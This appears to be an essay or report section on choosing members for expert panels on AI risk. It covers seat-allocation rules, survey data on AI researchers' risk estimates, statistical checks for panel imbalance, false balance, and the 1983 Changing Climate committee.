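Opposed experts therefore improve a panel's estimate if they bring facts that the others lack, or if their errors partly cancel, but nobody has shown that either happens on panels about AI risk. A panel could at least collect some evidence by asking members for private estimates before they meet and again when the draft is finished. If the estimates changed, the panel could ask members why, as the institute did, to find out whether they were responding to a good argument or to the news.

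There is better evidence that including opponents can improve a panel's account of the arguments. After eight weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues could report that both sides expected very capable AI this century, that they disagreed mostly about speed and about whether AI would kill everyone, and that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would matter to both. The UN panel's first report gave only a general statement of "broad consensus". The method has had similar results in other sciences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gives the views of researchers who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Researchers rarely gave up their original theory, but many learned more about when it applied.

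Opponents may not need to sit on a panel for this. *Why They Disagree* sorts the disagreements about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and a panel's staff could do the same with published work. The IPCC already expects its authors to describe well-supported views that they reject. But the participants in the 2023 study wrote their good summaries after weeks in which they could ask a real opponent what he meant. Authors who have only read the other side will probably write worse summaries, and no opponent will be there to correct them.

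None of these experiments measured whether readers trust a mixed panel more, but the 2023 study recorded what participants said would change their own minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The second most informative question for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from the answer. If readers behave similarly, a report signed only by people who already worry about AI will have little effect on those who do not, even if its argument is excellent.

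## How many seats a minority view should get

A selector who has decided that a panel needs people who disagree with most of their field still has to decide how many to appoint. She could use any of three rules. Proportional selection gives each view seats according to its share of the reference population, the group of experts with which she compares the panel. Spanning selection gives every credible position at least one seat, whatever its share. The equal seats rule gives opposed positions the same number of seats.

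Neither the National Academies nor the IPCC commits to any of these rules, though the IPCC's aim of covering "the range" of views is closest to spanning selection.

### What a random draw would give

The simplest way to approximate proportional selection is to draw the members at random. If a share p of the field holds a view and the panel has n members, the expected number of seats for that view is np, and the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives both figures for a panel of 15, where "equal" seats means seven for the minority and eight for everyone else.

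| Share of the field | Chance that nobody on the panel holds the view | Expected seats | One reserved seat, relative to expected | Seven seats, relative to expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63% | 0.45 | 2.2 times | 15.6 times |
| 10% | 21% | 1.5 | 0.67 times | 4.7 times |
| 40% | 0.05% | 6 | 0.17 times | 1.2 times |

If 3 percent of the field holds a view, one reserved seat gives it more than twice its proportional weight, but only about half a seat too many. Equal seats would give it six and a half too many. If 40 percent holds the view, equal seats are nearly right, and one reserved seat is five too few. Spanning selection therefore works as a minimum, but a selector who treats it as a quota and stops after appointing one person from each camp will badly underrepresent large minorities.

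Proportional selection can leave out small views, because 0.45 of a seat rounds to none. A random draw is proportional only on average. If 40 percent of the field holds a view, a random panel of 15 will give that view a majority about 21 percent of the time. A selector can avoid this by dividing the field into camps and drawing a proportional number from each, but she needs to know how big the camps are.

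She could also draw members at random and replace one only if a credible view is missing. This raises the expected number of seats for the 3 percent view from 0.45 to 1.08 and leaves the 40 percent view with almost exactly six.

### What a seat changes

How much the split of seats matters depends on how the panel reports. Suppose one camp puts the risk of a disaster at 10 percent, the other puts it at 0.1 percent, and nobody changes their mind. The table shows what a panel of 15 would publish under different splits.

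| Members at 10% and at 0.1% | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% only |
| 14 and 1 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 10% | 0.1% to 10% |
| 12 and 3 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 10% | 0.1% to 10% |
| 8 and 7 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 10% | 0.1% to 10% |
| 7 and 8 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 10% |

Each seat that moves to the sceptics lowers the mean by 0.66 percentage points, so a selector who changes a 12 to 3 panel into an 8 to 7 panel cuts the published risk by about a third without any new evidence. The median stays the same until the panel has eight sceptics, then falls by a factor of 100. A majority vote, such as the EU panel's vote on a formal warning, works the same way as the median.

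If a panel reports the range of its members' estimates, only the first seat given to a minority view affects the result. When one member estimates 0.1 percent and the rest estimate 10 percent, the panel reports "0.1 to 10 percent", and it would report the same range if seven members gave the low estimate. Readers can't tell these cases apart, so a panel that publishes a range should also publish how many members support each estimate.

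When a text needs everyone's consent, a single dissenter has great power because she can refuse to sign. Her colleagues may soften a sentence to keep her support, or write only that experts disagree. She has less power at the National Academies, where the others can keep their own wording and let her publish a dissent. Allies still help her in practice, because one person cannot help draft every chapter and may get tired of objecting alone.

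The panel should decide how it will report before anyone allocates seats. If it plans to vote or publish an average, the number of seats each view gets largely determines the result, and proportional selection is the safest rule. If it plans to set out the arguments and the evidence for each, every credible position needs a member who can explain it, and spanning selection makes more sense. Equal seats suit neither purpose well unless the field is about evenly divided.

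### How expert elicitation handles the choice

People who interview experts face the same choice. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their field, often as probability distributions. An interviewer might ask a climate scientist how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which values would astonish her, and how likely she thinks the values in between are. Each expert answers separately, so a junior scientist does not have to contradict a famous one in person.

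*Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) was an early example of expert elicitation on climate change, and several other groups did similar work over the next 15 years. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that such studies can account for what experts know about the flaws in climate models, so they may give a fuller picture of the uncertainty than the models do.

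To learn what the credible positions are, an interviewer needs people who can explain them well, not a representative sample. If she interviews 14 scientists who expect strong warming and one who expects little, the 14 to 1 ratio reflects whom she chose, not how common each view is in the field. She could have found a second doubter without changing anybody's opinion. For the same reason, she should not treat the average of the 15 answers as the view of climate scientists as a whole.

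Averaging can also produce a number that nobody has a reason to believe. Suppose one expert thinks clouds will strongly amplify warming and another thinks they will dampen it. The midpoint implies that clouds have very little effect, which both experts consider wrong. It may be more useful to show a decision-maker the two answers separately and work out whether her decision depends on which one is right.

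Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers expert judgements a valuable addition to other evidence, but says that different experts' judgements sometimes should not be combined. He also warns that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to research. In his view, it should build on the best research available and be used only where that research still leaves too much unknown for a timely decision.

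Loss of control over AI is a plausible case for the method, since there is no long record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A panel could interview its own members and outsiders this way, and print each answer with the reasons for it. Spanning selection would then do little harm, because an additional sceptic would add only one more answer. But readers will probably count the answers anyway, so to stop them from drawing the wrong conclusion, the panel has to use a survey to show how common each view is in the field.

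### Who is in the minority on AI risk?

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all the systems and incidents a panel would now discuss. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

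The survey asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

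A University College London survey seems to show something different. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server to take a survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by subject. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while malicious use came first with 10.6 percent. On a separate question, 9 percent said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses analysed are 4.3 percent of those invited.

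The newest poll is much smaller, with 103 AI researchers questioned by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

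The table converts these shares into seats on a panel of 15.

| Survey and fieldwork | View | Share | Proportional seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | 51% | 7.65 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | At least a 25% chance | 26% | 3.90 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Self-improving AI very plausibly a major risk within five years | 30.4% | 4.56 |
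| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 1.35 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | Existential risk is the biggest worry | 3% | 0.45 |

Somebody can therefore cite a large survey to support giving worried members hardly any seats on a panel, or half of them. The surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher may think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every day. AI Impacts' respondents answered this way. According to Portfolio, 83 percent found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

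The selector has to use the question that matches the panel's task. If the panel is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, she needs the probability question, and a list of top worries shows very little about who disagrees with whom. If the panel is to rank AI's harms for a government with a limited budget, the list of worries is more relevant.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the probability question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides the diversity of their concerns. This is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement of the probability, but a weaker reason to ignore the answers when composing a panel, because the selector wants to know what researchers believe, whether or not they are right.

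### Definitions and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts or a response rate.

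If a selector divides candidates at an estimate of 10 percent, the median expert's camp would depend on which scenario the selector had in mind. Two candidates may also agree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be but give different overall estimates because one expects it much sooner. Asking for estimates under both scenarios would separate disagreements about danger from disagreements about timing.

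The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. For the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. But the MIT study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

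### Whose opinions count, and who answers

Even when the question stays the same, survey results depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Looking for panel candidates mainly at conferences on AI risk is a similar mistake to using a lecture audience as the reference population for a scientific panel.

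The harder choice is between AI researchers in general and specialists in AI safety. The specialists have read more of the relevant arguments, but many chose their subject because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it, and a one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers at the leading AI companies are a third group, and AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents them because their employers publish less than they used to. A selector should probably calculate seats for at least two reference populations and explain which one she used.

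Low response rates add to the uncertainty, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

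AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey methodology gives several reasons to think this effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the whole sample, 5 percent, so people with a special interest in the danger did not produce that figure. The rest of the distribution could still be biased, and the share of researchers above 10 percent matters more for allocating seats than the median does.

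Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the effect of response bias in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, he reasoned, an observed share of 40 percent would correspond to a true share of about 20 percent. He found a threefold difference implausibly large. In the latest survey, it would reduce the worried share from 51 percent to 26 percent, and the worried camp's seats from 7.65 to 3.9. If worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to respond, which seems more plausible, the true share would be 41 percent, or about six seats. The survey can therefore rule out a panel with one worried member or with 14, but it cannot settle whether six or eight is correct.

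### A check that an outsider can run

An outsider with access to the members' publications can compare a panel with a survey. She first writes down which position and survey she will use. Two people then separately read each member's public statements and record whether the member holds the position, rejects it, or has not expressed a view. They resolve any differences between their records. Finally, she calculates how often a random draw from the surveyed population would produce a panel at least as lopsided.

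The method of O’Donovan and colleagues is a useful model for the reading. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then discussed and refined them before coding the rest. For comparisons between groups, such as men and women, they used a two-sample test of proportions and treated a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. That test needs large groups. For a panel of 15, the exact binomial formula is better. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that at least k of n random members hold it is

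P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

Suppose a panel of 15 is to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The outsider asks whether its members are more worried than AI researchers in general. She uses the AI Impacts survey, in which 51 percent of respondents gave "at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment." Her coders find a clear position for 12 panel members, ten of whom are at or above 10 percent. A random draw of 12 researchers would include about six who are.

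The formula gives a 2.3 percent chance of ten or more worried members. She doubles this to 4.5 percent because she would also have objected to a panel that was too sceptical. The result is just under the usual 5 percent limit, so the panel looks more worried than the field.

The three silent members could change that. If all of them privately put the risk below 10 percent, the panel has ten worried members out of 15, and a random draw would produce at least that many 17 percent of the time. If all three are worried, the total rises to 13 and the chance falls to 0.5 percent. The reference share matters too. If the true share were 60 percent instead of 51, the chance of ten or more out of 12 would be 8 percent. The outsider has good reason to ask the organisers how they chose the members, but only weak evidence that they packed the panel.

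Comparing a small panel with a random draw from the field can detect only some kinds of imbalance. If 3 percent of the field holds a view, its absence from a panel of 15 means little, but three holders would be suspicious because a random draw would produce that many less than 1 percent of the time. If 40 percent holds the view, a random draw would produce two or fewer holders only 2.7 percent of the time. Even so, a low probability does not prove a fault. A body that openly uses spanning selection intends to depart from a random draw, so outsiders should judge it by whether it covered the credible positions.

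Mistakes in the coding can produce a gap where there is none, or hide a real one:

- **Treating silence as doubt.** A member who has never written about extinction may be worried, unworried or undecided.
- **Guessing from a career.** As with the food additive panel, a biography does not reveal an opinion.
- **Matching different questions.** A signature on a letter that calls AI an extinction risk does not reveal whether the signatory thinks the chance is 1 percent or 50.
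- **Drawing categories too narrowly.** O'Donovan and colleagues coded "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, and 4 percent named it. Somebody who merges the two could more than double the share of worried researchers.
- **Mixing dates.** The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled between 2023 and 2024, so a member's statement from 2026 may differ from a 2024 survey because opinion has moved everywhere.
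- **Comparing public with private answers.** People with strong opinions write more articles about them, while a survey also reaches those who would never publish a number.
- **Choosing the cut-off afterwards.** An outsider who tries 5, 10 and 25 percent and reports only the most lopsided result has made the 5 percent limit meaningless.

The coders can reduce several of these errors by working from statements with the names removed and ignoring anything a member said after joining the panel, since colleagues may have influenced it. They should also publish the sentence on which they based each decision, so that a panellist who thinks they have misread her can correct them.

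## When viewpoint balance becomes false balance

A gap between a panel and a survey may be deliberate. Selectors sometimes give opponents of the usual view more seats than their numbers would earn, and the argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Panels overlook errors that all their members share.
2. People who disagree with the members are more likely to find those errors.
3. Agreement among opponents is better evidence for a conclusion than agreement among people chosen because they already agreed.

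The philosopher Helen Longino defends similar claims about shared errors and critics. Scientists rely on background assumptions when they decide what a measurement is evidence for, and people who all make the same assumption rarely notice it. According to Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science*, which summarises her account, mixed communities have more potential for objectivity because their members can recognise and revise each other's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* calls this kind of philosophy "reformist" because it treats scientific knowledge as irreducibly social.

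Longino thinks disagreement needs four conditions to produce useful criticism: scientists have established places to criticise each other, they appeal to shared public standards, the community responds to criticism, and qualified people have equal intellectual authority. These conditions seem to apply to critics too, so someone who keeps repeating an objection and ignores the answers is not taking part in the kind of criticism she describes.

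### Do opponents find shared errors?

*Changing Climate*, a 1983 National Academies report, contains a good example of a shared assumption. Researchers commonly projected carbon dioxide levels by assuming that fossil fuel use would grow at a constant rate. If it grew by 4.3 percent a year, carbon dioxide would double by 2035. William Nordhaus, an economist on the committee, looked for long-term models of energy use and found none, so he built one with low, medium and high values for population growth, economic growth and other variables. His average case put the doubling at around 2070. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that his estimates agree with those the IPCC published in 2007.

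The Nordhaus case supports the claim that panels can overlook shared errors, but it supports viewpoint balance less strongly. Nordhaus noticed the problem because he was an economist, and he could have done so without disagreeing with anyone about the dangers of warming. Balancing the panel by discipline alone would have had the same benefit.

Opponents may also share the mistaken assumption, as both groups of forecasters did over hydrogen prices. And Longino's conditions apply to scientific communities, which already have journals and conferences for criticism. Her argument gives a panel good reason to listen to critics and answer them, but it does not show that critics have to be members.

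The best reason to make critics members of a panel is that their colleagues will find them harder to ignore. A member can ask the same awkward question at every meeting for a year, whereas an outsider sends one set of comments. Judging by the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, though, that persistence is more likely to improve a panel's description of a dispute than to correct its estimates.

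### What a joint signature proves

Probability partly explains why agreement among opponents is persuasive. Suppose a reader thinks a finding is as likely to be true as false. If every panel member would have signed it whatever the evidence showed, their signatures should not change his estimate. But if the panel includes an opponent who would sign with a probability of 60 percent if the finding is true and 10 percent if it is false, her signature should raise his estimate to about 86 percent, because she is six times as likely to sign a true finding as a false one.

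That result holds only if she is free to refuse. If pressure from colleagues raises her chance of signing a false finding from 10 to 40 percent, her signature raises the reader's probability only to 60 percent. An opponent who would never sign tells the reader nothing, because her refusal does not depend on the evidence. The National Academies' requirement that panel members have an open mind is therefore important to this argument.

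Readers usually cannot tell how freely a panel member signed a report, and historians still disagree about how freely the members signed *Changing Climate*. Congress had asked for the study in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which also promoted synthetic fuels made from coal and shale. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee. Its members included the economists William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling, and George Woodwell, who had warned the government that synthetic fuels would aggravate the carbon dioxide problem. The committee recommended more research but no immediate change in energy policy, and Nierenberg described its attitude as "concern, but not panic".

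Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell challenged this apparent agreement in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008). They argued that scientists were approaching a consensus for action by 1980. They also argued that Nierenberg had deliberately altered the report's summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' worries and emphasise the economists' views. If they are right, several distinguished scientists endorsed conclusions they did not hold.

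Nierenberg and colleagues reply that the members did agree. They point out that Congress had asked about economic and social effects, so it was not the chairman's doing that the committee included two economists. The researcher Jesse Ausubel wrote most of the synthesis, the 90-page chapter of joint conclusions, and the committee spent two days reviewing it in March 1983. According to the preface, there were "no major dissents". John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward if a member had explicitly objected. He also doubted that Nierenberg could have bullied scientists of this calibre.

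The reply also puts the report's caution in historical context. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the government mainly on defence, had written in 1979 that the uncertainties were too great for far-reaching action. The EPA published a much more alarming forecast in the same week as *Changing Climate*, but it too found no realistic policy that would delay warming by much.

Nicolas Nierenberg, the reply's first author, is the chairman's son, so he had a personal reason to defend the report. Still, his case looks stronger when checked against the documents. For instance, Oreskes and her colleagues had suggested that the chairman's work for Ronald Reagan's transition team helped explain his selection, but the Academies' climate board had first picked him to lead its work on carbon dioxide about a year before Reagan's election.

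Nierenberg and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the chapters could hardly conflict because each dealt with a different topic. Whoever summarises eight topics has to decide which matter most, and a physicist and an economist may decide differently even if they accept every sentence in each other's chapters. The lack of recorded dissent in the minutes does not show that members agreed on emphasis, because they may not have objected to an emphasis as they would have to a false statement.

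There is therefore no good evidence that the chairman overrode his committee, and no way to know what summary each member would have written alone. A panel could avoid this uncertainty by asking each member to record, before publication, how strongly they support each main finding.

### What a seat gives a weak view

Opponents of viewpoint balance argue that a panel seat gives a poorly supported view undeserved influence over the text, rewards whoever promoted it, and makes it appear to have equal standing.

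*Changing Climate* shows how a committee member can move a published figure without persuading his colleagues that he is right. Woodwell estimated that deforestation and other changes on land released between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year. Several colleagues thought this too high, and some suspected that the land was absorbing carbon. The committee compromised on about 2 billion tons, the most that models of the atmosphere and oceans could accommodate. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, later research found that plants and soils had been absorbing carbon, so even the compromise had the wrong sign. Had Woodwell been right, the same compromise would look like a success for viewpoint balance.

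Rules that guarantee seats to every position are a problem when a company or campaign wants a settled question to look open, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking and cancer. In a field of 3,000 specialists with a panel of 15, a company would have to win over about 200 specialists to gain one more seat under proportional selection. If every position gets a seat, the company needs only one person with a respectable CV. If two opposing positions must have equal numbers of seats, that one person is enough to entitle the company's position to seven.

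A dissenting scientist may honestly hold a view that suits an industry, and her funding does not prove her wrong. But a selector who gives seats to positions regardless of their support has to be much stricter about which positions are credible.

A person in authority can also raise a view's standing just by taking it seriously. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001), an essay on Longino, begins with the South African president Thabo Mbeki. His public doubts about the cause of AIDS brought new attention to a few researchers who rejected the mainstream account of HIV's role. Mainstream scientists objected because the dissidents' view could have disastrous consequences for treatment.

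### Do readers mistake two voices for two equal camps?

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether opposed comments mislead people who also know exactly how many experts hold each view. In his first set of experiments, Americans recruited online saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. All participants then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website.

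The excerpts made participants slightly worse at telling praised films from disputed ones. The gap between their average estimates for the two kinds shrank from 35.4 to 34.3 points in one version, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in another that required them to rate each excerpt first. The excerpts had a larger effect on how much the critics seemed to agree. Participants who saw only the numbers rated the critics' agreement 3.63 on average, while those who also read the opposed excerpts rated it 2.53.

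Koehler's second experiment used a panel of leading American economists. Each of the 402 participants read one statement about economic policy and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists nearly all agreed with two of the four statements. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules on cars' fuel economy, and 2 percent disagreed. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed). Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

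The comments lowered perceived agreement mainly on the statements that nearly all the economists supported. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, and it was not statistically significant when participants predicted how 20 more economists would answer.

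Koehler acknowledges that the experiments did not cover any scientific topic. He reviews earlier studies in which "balanced" newspaper articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts disagreed more than they do. The two other studies he cites, on different scientific subjects, had mixed results.

These findings do not carry over directly to a list of panellists, because Koehler's participants read two people contradicting each other, while someone reading such a list may not know that anyone disagrees. A closer parallel is a report published with a dissent, or a launch at which journalists interview one member from each side. The distortion could be worse in those cases, because panels rarely publish the number of experts on each side, which Koehler gave his participants.

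Hiding dissent can also mislead people. When Koehler showed excerpts from two typical film reviews instead of two extreme ones, the rating of the critics' agreement rose to 4.48, above the 3.63 from people who saw only the numbers. A panel that lets only its moderate members speak to the press may therefore make experts seem more united than they are. Koehler suggests testing whether presenting comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view would reduce the distortion. A panel with one dissenter among 15 could try something similar by publishing short statements from all 15.

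### Balancing one panel with another

The US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, had a different idea of balance when he convened the five sceptics of the Climate Working Group. The argument for such a group is that mainstream scientists dominate the existing panels, so adding a panel of critics makes the advice as a whole more balanced, even though the panel itself is one-sided. Courts provide a respectable precedent, since nobody expects the defence lawyer to present the prosecution's case.

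A court works this way because a judge hears both sides before deciding. The EPA relied on the group's report before outside scientists could respond to it, and unlike a judge, the agency was defending its own proposal.

The argument also assumes that earlier panels were one-sided because somebody kept critics out, which the published figures on IPCC selection do not establish. Koehler cites research finding that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. If that is roughly right, a panel with few or no doubters may reflect the field. Giving a report by five doubters equal standing with that panel's report would then apply the equal seats rule to reports instead of people.

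The most damaging objection to Wright's Climate Working Group follows from the case for viewpoint balance. If panels overlook errors that their members share, a panel made up entirely of sceptics will overlook the sceptics' errors. The group was such a panel, even though it was meant to correct this fault. House Republicans accused the National Academies' greenhouse gas committee of the same fault. The Academies could not fairly answer by saying that the Climate Working Group was biased too, but they could answer by showing that few qualified people disputed the main finding.

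A one-sided group can still be useful if its sponsor openly says it is one-sided. Critics who write without interruption may produce a clearer case than they could on a mixed panel. The sponsor should describe the result as a brief for one position, invite a reply from the other side, and wait for the reply before acting on either.

### Four tests for a dissenting view

The arguments on both sides suggest what a selector should ask before she gives a dissenting view a seat.

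1. Can other people inspect the evidence? Longino's shared standards are useless if colleagues have to take a claim on trust, and secret data would suit anyone who wanted to manufacture doubt.
2. Does somebody who holds the view know the subject well enough to defend it? Fame in another field is not a substitute, and neither is a large following.
3. Is the dispute about facts? Two people may agree about every effect of a policy and disagree about whether it is worth the cost. More evidence will not settle that, and a seat on a scientific panel would make a preference look like a finding.
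4. Are people who know the evidence really divided? A survey of specialists can help here, provided it asks the question the panel has to answer.

A panel should not reserve a seat for a view that lacks adequate evidence or competent proponents. Elected politicians or a committee of representatives should handle disputes over values, though a panel can explain how its conclusions would change under different values.

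The question about division needs more care, because correct new ideas start with few supporters. If a competent researcher has open evidence on a factual question but almost no colleagues agree with her, the panel should hear her and publish an answer, but it need not let her help draft the report. The AIDS dissidents were at best in this position. If specialists are substantially divided over a view, it deserves a seat, and the number of seats should depend on how the panel plans to report.

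### Three questions about AI

An AI panel should apply the tests to each question separately, because the same person may be a crank on one question and a useful critic on another.

| Question | Open evidence | Competence | Facts or values | Division among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a given AI system break into computers under test? | Yes, if the tester releases the records | Security researchers and test designers | Facts | Probably small on the result, larger on what it implies |
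| Has AI reduced employment? | Mostly | Labour economists | Facts | Substantial |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Arguments are open, but there are no past cases | Disputed | Facts, though people easily mix in values | Very large |

Suppose testers set an AI system to attack 100 simulated networks and it gets into 60 of them. A dissenter who insists that AI systems cannot carry out attacks should have a seat on the panel only if he can explain the 60 successes. Another dissenter may accept these results but argue that real networks have defenders who would have noticed the attacks. That is a serious objection, and the panel needs someone who can assess it.

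The evidence test applies equally to alarming claims. If a company says its system is dangerously good at hacking but keeps the records secret, outsiders cannot check that claim any better than they could check a claim that the system is harmless. Evidence on this question also goes out of date quickly, so a sceptic who relies on tests of older systems may hold a view that was once correct but no longer is.

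Seating opponents is easiest to justify when the question is how automation affects jobs. The UN panel cites American and Danish findings that point in different directions, but both could be right, since the countries and workers differ. Two economists who interpret these findings differently could usefully spend a year working out whether the findings conflict. The panel should separate that question from whether governments should slow automation to protect workers, on which economists have no special authority.

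Anyone can examine the published arguments about extinction, but there is no record of past cases to check them against. Competence is also hard to establish, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. Specialists are clearly divided, though. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half the researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and the rest put it lower.

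A panel on this question should therefore include people from both halves. Critics on either side would struggle to call that false balance, because existing surveys and forecasts do not show that one side has much better support. But the panel should consider the probability separately from how much risk is acceptable, because two members who both say 1 percent may disagree completely about whether that justifies stopping development.

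The case for including both halves does not extend to every extreme position. The shares of researchers above and below 10 percent do not show how many consider extinction impossible or practically certain. Someone who holds either view can still offer good arguments, but a selector would need separate evidence of support for that view before reserving a seat for it.

### Other routes for a dissenter

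A dissenter can influence a report without joining the panel. The main ways to do this differ in when they start, how much power they give the dissenter, and their drawbacks.

| Route | What it gives the dissenter | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | A share in drafting and the right to dissent | One of perhaps 15 places, time spent bargaining, a risk of signalling parity |
| Peer review | A chance to criticise the whole draft | Months of delay; comments arrive late, and the authors can reject them |
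| Commissioned paper | A complete case under the dissenter's own name | A longer report; few people may read the paper |
| Hearing or workshop | Questions and answers before drafting | A day or two of meetings; an advantage for fluent speakers |
| Review editor | An official who checks that authors answer critics | An extra senior person for each chapter, who may be close to the authors |

The committee behind *Changing Climate* used several of these. It sent its draft to 16 outside reviewers and to the members of the Academies' climate board. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist and supporter of nuclear power, complained that the draft made the problem sound minor. He also wanted a prominent paragraph on nuclear energy, which he did not get. Another reviewer thought the committee had missed a chance to calm exaggerated fears. Nierenberg and colleagues infer that the committee could reasonably have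 thought its tone about right. Most of the reviews were favourable, which supports that inference, but the complaints from opposite directions do not support it, since one critic may be right and the other wrong.

Reviewers saw the draft in the spring of 1983, about six months before the Academies published the report in October. At that stage, even a reviewer with a decisive objection would have had to persuade people who thought they had nearly finished.

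Two workshops in early 1982 came at a better time. Roger Revelle, a committee member, invited experts from around the country to discuss rising seas and the Antarctic ice for two days, and water supplies for another two. Although the meetings took only four days and Revelle still decided what to keep, the experts' conclusions became the basis for much of his chapters.

The committee also published separately signed papers, so that members did not have to endorse the details of each other's work. This gave individual authors a lot of freedom, but most readers probably read only the executive summary. The full report ran to nearly 500 pages, and the *New York Times* printed the summary almost word for word the day after publication. A panel that commissions a dissenting paper should therefore include its main argument in the summary, together with the panel's answer.

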